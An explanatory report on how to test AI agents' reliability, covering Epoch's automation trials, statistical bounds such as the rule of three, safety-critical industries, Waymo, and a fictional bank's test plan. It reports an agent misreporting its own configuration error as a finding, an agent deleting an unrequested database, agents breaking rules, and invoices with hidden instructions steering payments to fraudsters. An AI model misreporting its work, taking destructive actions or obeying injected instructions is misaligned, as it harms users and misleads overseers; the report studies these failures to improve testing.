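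In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch marked AI models' work against the standard it expects of its employees. A score is the share of the marking criteria that the work meets, and 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. If a person had handed in the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

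While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An agent that makes this kind of mistake without supervision can confidently report a false conclusion.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models and published the results on 17 November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. When Epoch marked the work by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a company that used the index to choose between them would have missed the 17-point gap on this kind of work. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at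 analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent decide whether its own output is good enough.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look not yet ready. The tasks also come from a single research organisation with demanding standards, so the scores are good evidence about whether Epoch can hand over this work, but weaker evidence about whether a hospital or an airline could hand over its own.

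A broader comparison also found that agents fall well short of professionals. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that paid professionals have already completed, and human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, the model that scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, met that standard on 15.8% of the projects. The best agent met it on 2.5% when the index first came out. The testers had also improved the harness by then, so the increase isn't due only to the newer model. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

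Both of these tests measure the quality of finished work more than the danger of relying on it. Epoch's October test also gave each model only one attempt per task, so even a score of 100% wouldn't have shown that the model could repeat its success.

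## How much testing shows that serious failures are rare?

An agent that fails once in 20 runs on average still has a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that it is reliable. The rarer the failure a company is worried about, the more failure-free runs it needs to show that it is rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean runs can ask how large p would have to be to make such a record unlikely. The usual threshold is 5%:

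$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. This means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

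| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of runs beforehand. Someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will approve bad agents more than 5% of the time.

A test that allows no failures is also hard for good agents to pass. If the target is 99.9% reliability and an agent's true failure rate is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1/28 of the permitted rate.

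### Targets for serious failures

A company can work out its target failure rate from the number of tasks its agent does and the number of disasters the company could survive. If an agent does 10,000 tasks a day and the company can accept one deleted database in ten years, the target is at most one deletion in about 37 million tasks. Showing that the agent meets this target would take about 110 million test runs without a deletion.

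Other industries set targets of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This sounds extravagant, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing. Their paper and a later one, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give several other targets, to which the rule of three applies in the same way:

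| System | Highest permitted failure rate | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor | 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
| Protection system of a proposed newer UK reactor | 1 in a billion demands | 3 billion demands |
| Critical systems on civil aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | about 340,000 years |
| Safety processor for urban trains | 1 in a trillion hours | about 340 million years |

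The figures in years are for a single copy, and they assume a constant hazard rate.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The rule of three requires independent runs. If a tester runs 100 tasks 30 times each, the 3,000 results aren't independent, because an agent that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results on the same task are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical.

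Correlation makes an average less precise. The variance of the total over 30 runs of one task has 30 terms for the separate runs and 30 × 29 terms for pairs of runs, and each pair's term is ρ times as large as a single run's. The variance is therefore 1 + 29ρ times what it would be for independent runs. With m runs of each task and n runs in total, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

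$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth 3,000/15.5, or about 194. Running the same tasks more often hardly helps:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 199 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

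With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, repeating the tasks can never provide more evidence than 200 independent runs. The upper bounds are approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, since every result is the same, so they have to take a value from earlier tests. A high value is realistic for agents, since in METR's data all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time.

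If an agent will only ever do those 100 tasks, each repeated run counts as a full test. But a company whose agent handles whatever customers ask for needs to test it on many different tasks. The Princeton team used 26 airline tasks. An agent that never failed any of them, however often it repeated them, could still fail on up to about 11% of customers' other requests.

### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

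In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a single failure in a flight system that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies running day and night, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

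Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether testers could establish high reliability sooner by fixing each bug as it appears and predicting how reliability will improve. In the data they used, a program's early bugs showed up quickly, but the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. They explain that bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In a command-and-control system they studied, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

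A fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only way to be confident it hasn't seems to be another long period without failures. The same applies to an agent whose developer changes its prompt or replaces its model after a failure.

Another approach is to have several programs do the same job and vote on the result, but it is a poor assumption that their failures will be independent. If they were, and three programs each failed on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written by separate programmers, on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

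A company has the same problem if it uses a second model to check an agent's payments. If 1% of the agent's payments are bad and the checker misses 1% of bad payments, one payment in 10,000 will be bad and get through, as long as the checker catches this agent's mistakes as often as any others. If both models misread the same kind of invoice, many more bad payments will get through. To find out how many, the company would have to test the two models together, for as long as it would test any other system with the same target failure rate.

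Ashmore is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all cases. Littlewood and Strigini themselves complained in 2011 that people had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

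A company can test agents faster than aircraft because it can run thousands of copies at once. With 1,000 copies working in parallel, 300,000 runs of a ten-minute task would take 50 hours. Long tasks can be expensive to test, however. GPT-6 Astra's simulated year on Vending-Bench cost $810, so 300 simulated years without a failure would cost $243,000 and show only 99% reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even when tests are easy to run, the test setup and the grading may not be trustworthy. If a grader detects only half of all failures, the number of clean runs needed doubles. ShellBench's model judge probably missed about half of the real safety violations. If a grader never detects a certain kind of failure, extra runs won't reveal it.

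### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of testing an autonomous system against a known human failure rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, road crashes in the United States caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven.

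| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row applies the rule of three: three divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The last row gives the miles needed for a car that really is 20% safer to have an 80% chance of passing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars were safe enough.

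Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For serious-injury crashes, the reduction was 95%. Showing reductions this large takes far fewer miles than showing a 20% reduction.

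These are Waymo's own figures. Its most debatable adjustment is raising the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to police, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

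The record is weaker evidence about deaths because they are so rare. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even if there had been no deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Waymo gathered this evidence by running a taxi service on public roads, so Kalra and Paddock were right that such evidence would not be available before release.

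The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

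This is consistent with the 82%. A car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone isn't counted as an injury crash, and an average can look excellent while the cars handle one uncommon situation badly. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes a construction closure. Then 271 million miles would include only about 2,700 such miles. Even if nothing went wrong on any of them, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one failure every 900 miles past closures.

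### Learning more from fewer runs

One way to deal with uncommon situations is to test them more often than they occur and then correct for it. The overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_g s_g\, p_g,$$

where s_g is the share of real requests in group g and p_g is the failure rate in that group. Suppose 1% of an agent's requests involve deleting records. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include only about 30 of them. If the tester runs 3,000 different deletion requests instead and none fails, the upper bound for that group is 0.1%. Deletion requests would then cause failures in at most 0.001% of all requests, which would take 300,000 runs to show by random sampling.

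This hundredfold reduction in testing assumes that the other 99% of requests can't cause a serious failure, but the Replit agent deleted a database that nobody had asked it to delete. If the tester is unsure about routine requests and splits the 3,000 runs evenly between the two groups, a clean result gives an upper bound of about 0.2% for the routine group and for requests overall, which is worse than the 0.1% from a plain random sample. The tester also needs to know each group's share of the real work. If deletion requests make up 3% of it rather than 1%, they could cause three times as many failures as the tester calculated.

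Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test is too small to show. An ordinary test records only whether a prompt produced the unwanted behaviour, but they estimate how likely each prompt is to produce it. A prompt with a one in 1,000 chance of making a model give dangerous advice will look safe in nearly every single run, but its estimated probability reveals the danger. They found that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, so a tester can extend the trend to more prompts than were tested. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

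The method assumes that real users' prompts resemble the tested ones and that the trend continues. A failure with a separate cause, such as a date format that appears in one invoice in a million, may not follow the trend. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because when a failure depends on a long series of tool calls, a tester may need many full runs to estimate its probability for even one task.

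A tester can also use evidence from before the test, such as the agent's design or the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show how strong this evidence has to be. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer could conclude from the same test that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours only if they had believed nearly that before the test began.

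A developer's good record rarely justifies such a belief. If all n of its previous products met the target, and the observer has no other information, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, so the new agent still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but an agent built on a new model may have little in common with its predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

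Any remaining doubt also limits what a company can claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that experts should state their confidence formally, because a claim about reliability is rarely certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs, but has no idea how often it fails if that is wrong. In the worst case, it would fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next run could be as high as about 1%. A stricter claim, such as one failure in a million runs, would barely lower that figure unless the expert also reduced the 1% doubt.

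Limiting what the agent can do, as Replit did with its read-only copy of live data, is the remedy that depends least on sampling. The company then has much less to prove about the agent's judgment. It does have to show that the access control works, but this is easier because the control can be a small, conventional program that people can inspect and test thoroughly. A $200 limit per refund similarly caps the cost of each mistake, though not the number of mistakes.

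The company still has to look for ways an agent could get around the limit, such as finding an administrator's password in a file or issuing ten refunds of $200. It would repeat the mistake with the three voting programs if it multiplied the chance that an agent attempts a deletion by the chance that the block fails, because a blocked agent may look for another route.

### When an attacker chooses the input

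All the sampling methods estimate an average. If q(x) is how often an input x occurs in ordinary use, and f(x) is the chance that the agent fails on it, the average failure rate is

$$\sum_x q(x)\, f(x).$$

An attacker ignores q(x) and looks for the input with the highest f(x). If an agent always leaks records in response to one kind of email, and that kind makes up one in a billion of its ordinary messages, its average failure rate can match aviation's target. An attacker who knows about that kind of email will still succeed every time.

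Sampling from real attacks instead of ordinary messages doesn't remove the problem, because attackers can switch to new attacks. Even 300,000 runs without a failure against last month's attacks would show only that attacks drawn from the same collection rarely succeed.

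## When do difficulty and robustness tests disagree, and which should decide?

Difficulty and robustness tests can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose agent A succeeds 95% of the time on each of 100 tasks, with independent runs, while agent B always succeeds on 88 of them and always fails on the 12 hardest. A ranks higher on a difficulty ladder, because it usually completes even the hardest tasks and has the better average (95% against 88%). B ranks higher when each task is repeated and every run must succeed. It is already slightly ahead at three runs, and by eight runs A's pass^8 is only 66%, while B's is still 88%.

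The company can also have staff do the 12 tasks that B fails. It can't do this for A, because A could fail on any task. For every 100 tasks, using A would therefore result in about five failures, while using B would leave 12 tasks for staff to do. B is cheaper if a failure costs more than 2.4 times as much as having a person do the task. That is almost certainly true if the failure is a deleted database, but perhaps not if it is a misspelt name.

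Two things could reverse B's advantage. If a program can check the result, as with code that has good tests, the company can have A retry its failures. Two attempts give A a 99.75% chance of at least one success, while a second attempt doesn't help B. B's advantage also depends on recognising the 12 bad tasks when they arrive. A customer's request may not clearly belong to either group, and B will fail every bad task it receives.

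### Agents that researchers tested both ways

On Princeton University's tracker, the more accurate agents are usually more reliable too. The rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88 across the 15 agents, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated. But accuracy's correlation with each of the three parts of the reliability score ranges from about 0.90 for predictability to 0.57 for consistency and 0.50 for robustness. Predictability here is the Brier score, which rises almost automatically with accuracy if an agent usually reports high confidence. Accuracy is a much poorer guide to whether an agent will repeat its successes or cope with a reworded request.

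Accuracy is an even poorer guide to reliability among agents of similar ability. The four most accurate agents succeed on 74.6% to 80.0% of tasks, but the least accurate of the four has the highest overall reliability on the tracker, and the most accurate comes third. Repeating tasks and disturbing them can also produce opposite rankings. Of two agents that succeed on 50.3% and 52.8% of tasks, the first has the lowest outcome consistency of all 15 agents (0.55) and the highest robustness (0.99). The second is more consistent when a task is repeated (0.73) but near the bottom for robustness (0.85).

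*AgentPerturb* (2026) compared models' scores on a general capability index with the share of performance they lost under disturbance. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, yet their losses on one benchmark differed by more than a factor of ten. *AgentPerturb* recommends measuring robustness directly in the environment where the agent will work. That seems right, because the rankings of its ten models on its two benchmarks were almost unrelated. But noise in the scores could produce the same pattern, so the tenfold gap may be partly chance.

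A test that counts only an agent's best result can miss most of the effect of a disturbance. *Claw-Eval* (2026) injected errors into agents' runs and scored three attempts at each task. In its additional set of models, the errors mainly reduced consistency. The share of tasks solved all three times fell by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while the share solved at least once fell by 3.1.

#### Difficulty and model size

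GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, from simple look-ups to problems that need several tools, so Rabanser and colleagues could check whether reliability changes as tasks get harder. They found no systematic relation between difficulty and robustness. Models that handled disturbances well on easy questions tended to do so on hard ones too. That would help a tester who can disturb only short, easy tasks. However, most agents scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats at every level, which left little room for difficulty to make a difference, so a relation might still appear in a harsher test.

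Outcome consistency typically rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. The middle level was therefore not usually the least consistent, although one might expect it to be, since agents should nearly always pass the easy questions and nearly always fail the hard ones. Some models were most consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they failed them every time. Costs became less predictable as tasks got harder. Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on the harder questions, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "try harder" strategy.

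Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they fail uniformly. *Beyond pass@1* found, in 23,392 runs of ten open models, that the success rates of the four strongest models varied more than twice as much across long tasks as across short ones, while those of the weakest two varied less than half as much.

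Most of that difference follows from the averages. The weakest model succeeded on 18% of the shorter tasks and 5% of the longer ones, and a success rate near zero leaves little room for variation. The strongest models fell from over 90% to between 73% and 83%, where results can vary more. *Beyond pass@1* advises companies to prefer models with both high success and a large increase in variance, but variance that follows from the averages is not a reason to prefer a model. For the same reason, a consistency score means little unless it is reported with the success rate.

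The same study reports that rankings differ substantially between short and very long tasks, which overstates the difference, since the top four models are the same at both lengths. GLM-4.5 Air came first on short tasks, with 94.9%, and fourth on very long ones, with 66.7%, but its lead on short tasks was within the margin of error. Both rankings also use the ordinary success rate, so they compare two levels of difficulty rather than capability with reliability.

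#### Four successes in a row

METR ran the same tasks several times, so its data allow a more direct comparison. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) used those runs to estimate the length of task at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's older set of tasks and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. An agent with an 8-hour horizon would therefore have an even chance of four successes in a row on tasks that take a person a little under three and a half hours.

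If every agent were like B, and always or never solved a given task, the two horizons would be the same. If an agent were equally likely to solve every task of a given length, each run would need an 84% chance of success for all four runs to succeed half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). On METR's curve with a slope of 1, that would make the four-run horizon 5.3 times shorter than the single-run horizon. The measured ratio is between 1 and 5.3, so real agents have some failures like A's and some like B's.

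With horizons doubling every 131 days, a ratio of 2.39 amounts to a delay of a little over five months. This short delay favours the view that growing capability will also improve reliability. But a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is a low standard for high-stakes work, and an average over models doesn't show whether any of them would change rank.

### Does enough capability make reliability tests unnecessary?

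Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would need no separate reliability test, just as a classifier that made no errors couldn't treat one group worse than another. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents improve. While agents still fail, two equally accurate ones can fail in different ways, and a company can safely use one whose failures it can identify in advance. Their threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work is 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

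Recent results give the opposing view more support. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), 13 models tried each task four times. On the baseline tasks, the share that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 solved at least once was only 9 to 11 points higher than the share they solved every time. For the next three models, the gap was 24 to 26 points. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) retested agents on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, after scores had come close to the maximum. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

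Rule-breaking has a similar pattern. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker broke a rule in 33% of tasks and the most accurate in about 1%, roughly a thirtyfold difference. Their failure rates, 83% and 20%, differ only about fourfold. The general finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore doesn't describe violations, which matters to a company if they are its main concern.

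Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of their reliability scores, which would reach 100% in three years. Even if they are right, each cut could come quickly. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, the odds of failure on tasks of a fixed length halve each time the horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a tenfold cut takes about 14 months. At that rate, an agent that now succeeds on 80% of tasks of some length would reach 99.9% in a little under three years and 99.999% in a little over five.

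This is the best argument for redundancy, but its weak point is the assumption that the failure rate can approach zero. Longer horizons won't remove failures unrelated to task length, such as misread instructions, and strong models' uneven results on Humanity's First Exam suggest that some of these could remain. METR's tasks are also mostly software work that a program can check, and progress may be slower on other kinds of work.

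Higher accuracy also hasn't always come with improvements in other properties. In the CORE-Bench study, agents passed 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Staff who reviewed every result below 50% confidence would probably check most of the work. On the Princeton tracker, an agent with 79.0% accuracy broke rules in about 6% of tasks, while one with 80.0% accuracy broke them in about 1%. In the study of 13 models, even the five strongest lost both capability and steadiness on harder tasks.

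So reliability testing may eventually become redundant for accidental failures in some kinds of work, but it isn't redundant for the agents that researchers have tested so far. Even if it were, a company wouldn't save much testing, because showing 99.9% accuracy would take about 3,000 runs without a failure on different ordinary tasks, and those runs would already be much of the reliability testing it meant to skip.

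### Matching the test to the decision

The tests answer different questions, and their costs differ just as widely:

| Test | What it shows | What it misses | Example of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty ladder | The hardest work the agent can do | Whether it will succeed next time, and what else it does on the way | Up to 160 hours of skilled work for four people to time one 40-hour task |
| Repeated runs | Which tasks always succeed, always fail or vary | Failures under conditions that the test leaves out | Less than one cent per run with open models in *Beyond pass@1* |
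| Disturbed runs | How much performance the agent loses under a particular fault or change | Faults that nobody thought to include | Four times as many runs in *Claw-Eval* |
| Survival test | When failures happen during long work | Failures after the test period | $810 for a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Astra |
| Red-teaming | Harm that an attacker can definitely cause | Attacks that nobody tried | $40,000 in prizes for a three-week public competition |

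Tests meant to warn of dangerous abilities should measure the best an agent can do, so the difficulty ladder should take priority over robustness tests. Even an inconsistent agent can be dangerous, because an attacker can keep paying for runs until one succeeds. Testers should use the best harness and the largest budget they can manage, and score the results with pass@k. The main concern is that weak elicitation will produce a low score.

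Before approving an agent for use, an organisation needs to know the worst the agent will do within its operating conditions. The difficulty ladder is still useful, because there is little point in injecting faults into a task that the agent can't do even without them. Once the agent can do the task, a higher place on the ladder shouldn't make up for erratic results or serious violations. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, and raise the requirements as human review decreases.

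A single run is especially misleading for this decision. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 language models three times each as tools for automating medical assessments. Several made no errors in the runs they finished but failed completely in at least one of the three. A tester who saw only a good run would have ranked them among the best. An average that counted unfinished runs as failures would have revealed part of the problem, but only over repeated runs. These were language models rather than agents.

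When someone is trying to make the agent fail, the company needs to know the worst an attacker can do. Neither a ladder nor random disturbances can establish this, and the Princeton study excludes attacks by design. The company should rely on red-teaming instead, which can reverse the choice between agents A and B. Suppose the tasks are refund claims, and failing means paying a fraudulent one. Each attempt against A works 5% of the time, so a fraudster needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of at least one payment. A fraudster who finds one of B's 12 bad tasks gets paid every time. The predictable failures that made B the better choice for unattended work therefore make it easier to exploit than A, unless the company blocks those 12 kinds of claim before they reach the agent.

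## What should a full test programme contain, and who should run it?

Accidents, long shifts and attacks require different tests, so an organisation needs to combine these tests in one plan and decide in advance which results it will accept. The example used here is a fictional bank that wants an agent to decide 900 refund requests a day and pay 100 invoices a day for its small-business customers. Staff currently do both jobs. All figures about the bank are illustrative.

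### State the operating conditions

The bank begins by writing down what the agent is for. The agent will decide on refunds of fees and card charges up to $200 and pay invoices up to $5,000. It can read a customer's messages, attachments and account history, and it can issue refunds and send payments. Only logged-in customers can use it, and only in English. Requests that involve a court case or a customer who has died go to staff. The bank also records the exact versions of the model, the prompt and the harness.

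This step guards against using an agent for work it wasn't tested on. Without a written limit, someone will eventually connect an agent that did well on refunds to the mortgage system, even though the refund tests don't show how it handles mortgages. Testers can also sample from the written conditions. If one request in ten is an invoice, they know how much weight to give invoices.

### List the hazards and rank them

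Next, people from the fraud, payments and customer-service teams go through the agent's permissions one at a time and ask what harm the worst mistake with each could cause.

| Hazard | Likely cause | Cost of one event | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund decision | Misread request or policy | Up to $200 | Low |
| Invoice paid wrongly or twice | Misread document, or a timeout after the payment went through | Up to $5,000 | Medium |
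| Payment to a fraudster | Instructions hidden in an invoice | Up to $5,000, many times over | High |
| One customer's records sent to another | Agent opens the wrong account | Nobody can undo it | High |

A team that skips this step tends to test whatever it has data for. The bank has years of refund records but no record of anyone attacking an agent, so it would probably test its least serious hazard most thoroughly.

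The bank will have to answer for the agent's mistakes. A Princeton University document cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The same document borrows an idea from car makers, who also look for situations in which every component works as designed and the car still does something unsafe. Suppose that, as designed, the agent refunds any charge reported within 30 days and the account history updates once an hour. A customer who reports the same charge twice within the hour could get two refunds.

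### Set the pass marks before testing

The bank sets its pass marks before it sees the results, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose marks that the agent has already met. It bases them on the error rates it can tolerate. Its own staff get about 1% of refunds wrong, so the agent must get less than 1% wrong. A wrong payment can cost 25 times as much as a wrong refund, so the limit for payments is 0.1%. The sample sizes follow from the rule of three and its versions for one or two failures, at 95% confidence.

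| Hazard | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund decision | 630 different past requests | At most 2 wrong (a rate below 1%) |
| Wrong payment | 6,300 different past invoices | At most 2 wrong (a rate below 0.1%) |
| Double payment after a fault | 1,000 payments, each with an injected fault | None |
| Payment to a fraudster | Three weeks of attacks by eight people and an automated attacker, in 40 scenarios | None in any scenario |
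| Honest request refused | 1,000 different honest requests | At most 12 refused (a rate below 2%) |

The agent has to meet every mark, so a good result on refunds can't make up for a bad one on fraud. Allowing two wrong payments makes the test less likely to fail a reliable agent. An agent with a true error rate of one payment in 5,000 would have an 87% chance of passing. If the bank instead asked for 3,000 payments without a mistake, it could show the same thing with fewer runs, but that agent would have only a 55% chance of passing.

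The table has no sampling test for leaked records because the bank wants leaks to be rarer than one in a million requests, and showing that would take three million runs without a leak. Instead, the bank designs the tool that opens records to accept only the account of the customer who has logged in, and the red team tries to get around that rule.

How well an agent must perform depends on the work it does. Researchers at Princeton University advise requiring higher consistency and safety scores for a chatbot that handles financial transactions than for an internal research assistant.

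### Choose the tests and run them on the complete agent

The bank tests the agent with its real prompt, tools, permissions and harness, connected to a copy of the bank's systems that holds only test accounts. The model's published scores come from someone else's harness, and changing the harness can change results a great deal. The copy must imitate the slowness and occasional failures of the real systems and have no route to real accounts. AISI's incident in July 2026 shows why the copy must be cut off from real accounts.

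The bank starts with a cheap test, giving the agent 50 of the hardest past cases. If the agent can't do them at all, the bank can narrow the operating conditions before paying for anything larger. It then repeats 100 requests ten times each to find the kinds of request the agent handles inconsistently. The fault test concentrates on the most dangerous fault, a timeout that arrives after a payment has gone through, because an agent that tries again will pay twice. About one real payment in 100 would meet a fault. If 1,000 runs with this timeout produce no double payments, the bank can estimate that the timeout would cause them in at most 0.3% of those cases, or about three in 100,000 payments overall.

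The agent works through each day's invoices in one session, so the bank runs its 6,300 invoices as 63 simulated days of 100. The payment test is then also a survival test. (Mistakes on the same day may share a cause, so even two wrong payments would prove slightly less than the table claims.)

Suppose these are the results:

| Test | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund decisions | 1 wrong in 630 | Yes |
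| Payments | 5 wrong in 6,300 | No |
| Double payments after faults | 0 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Fraud | Attackers got paid in 3 of 40 scenarios | No |
| Honest requests refused | 9 in 1,000 | Yes |

The bank decides to move refunds to a staged release. The agent may prepare each payment, but a person has to send it. At three minutes per invoice, this takes staff five hours a day.

The successful attacks used invoices with a notice that the supplier had changed its bank account. In response, the bank adds a conventional program that blocks payments to any account the customer hasn't already approved. Four of the five wrong payments came after the 60th invoice of the day. That would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that long sessions cause mistakes. The bank still starts a new session every 25 invoices because doing so is easy.

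Both changes produce a new agent, so the bank has to repeat the payment tests. An agent that should fail may have up to a 5% chance of passing each time, and up to a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The bank therefore limits the number of attempts and uses new invoices for each. Collecting another 6,300 invoices at 100 a day takes about three months.

### Release in stages

Passing the tests doesn't settle the matter for refunds either. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies can game reliability scores, and that an agent may be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something the user doesn't want. They treat good scores as necessary for release but not sufficient. Past requests may also differ from future ones. So the bank adds permissions slowly:

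| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow (two weeks) | Record a decision that nobody acts on, while staff decide as usual | Under 1% of 9,000 decisions wrong |
| Approval (four weeks) | Propose a decision, which staff accept or reject | Still under 1% wrong, and staff catch 90% of planted mistakes |
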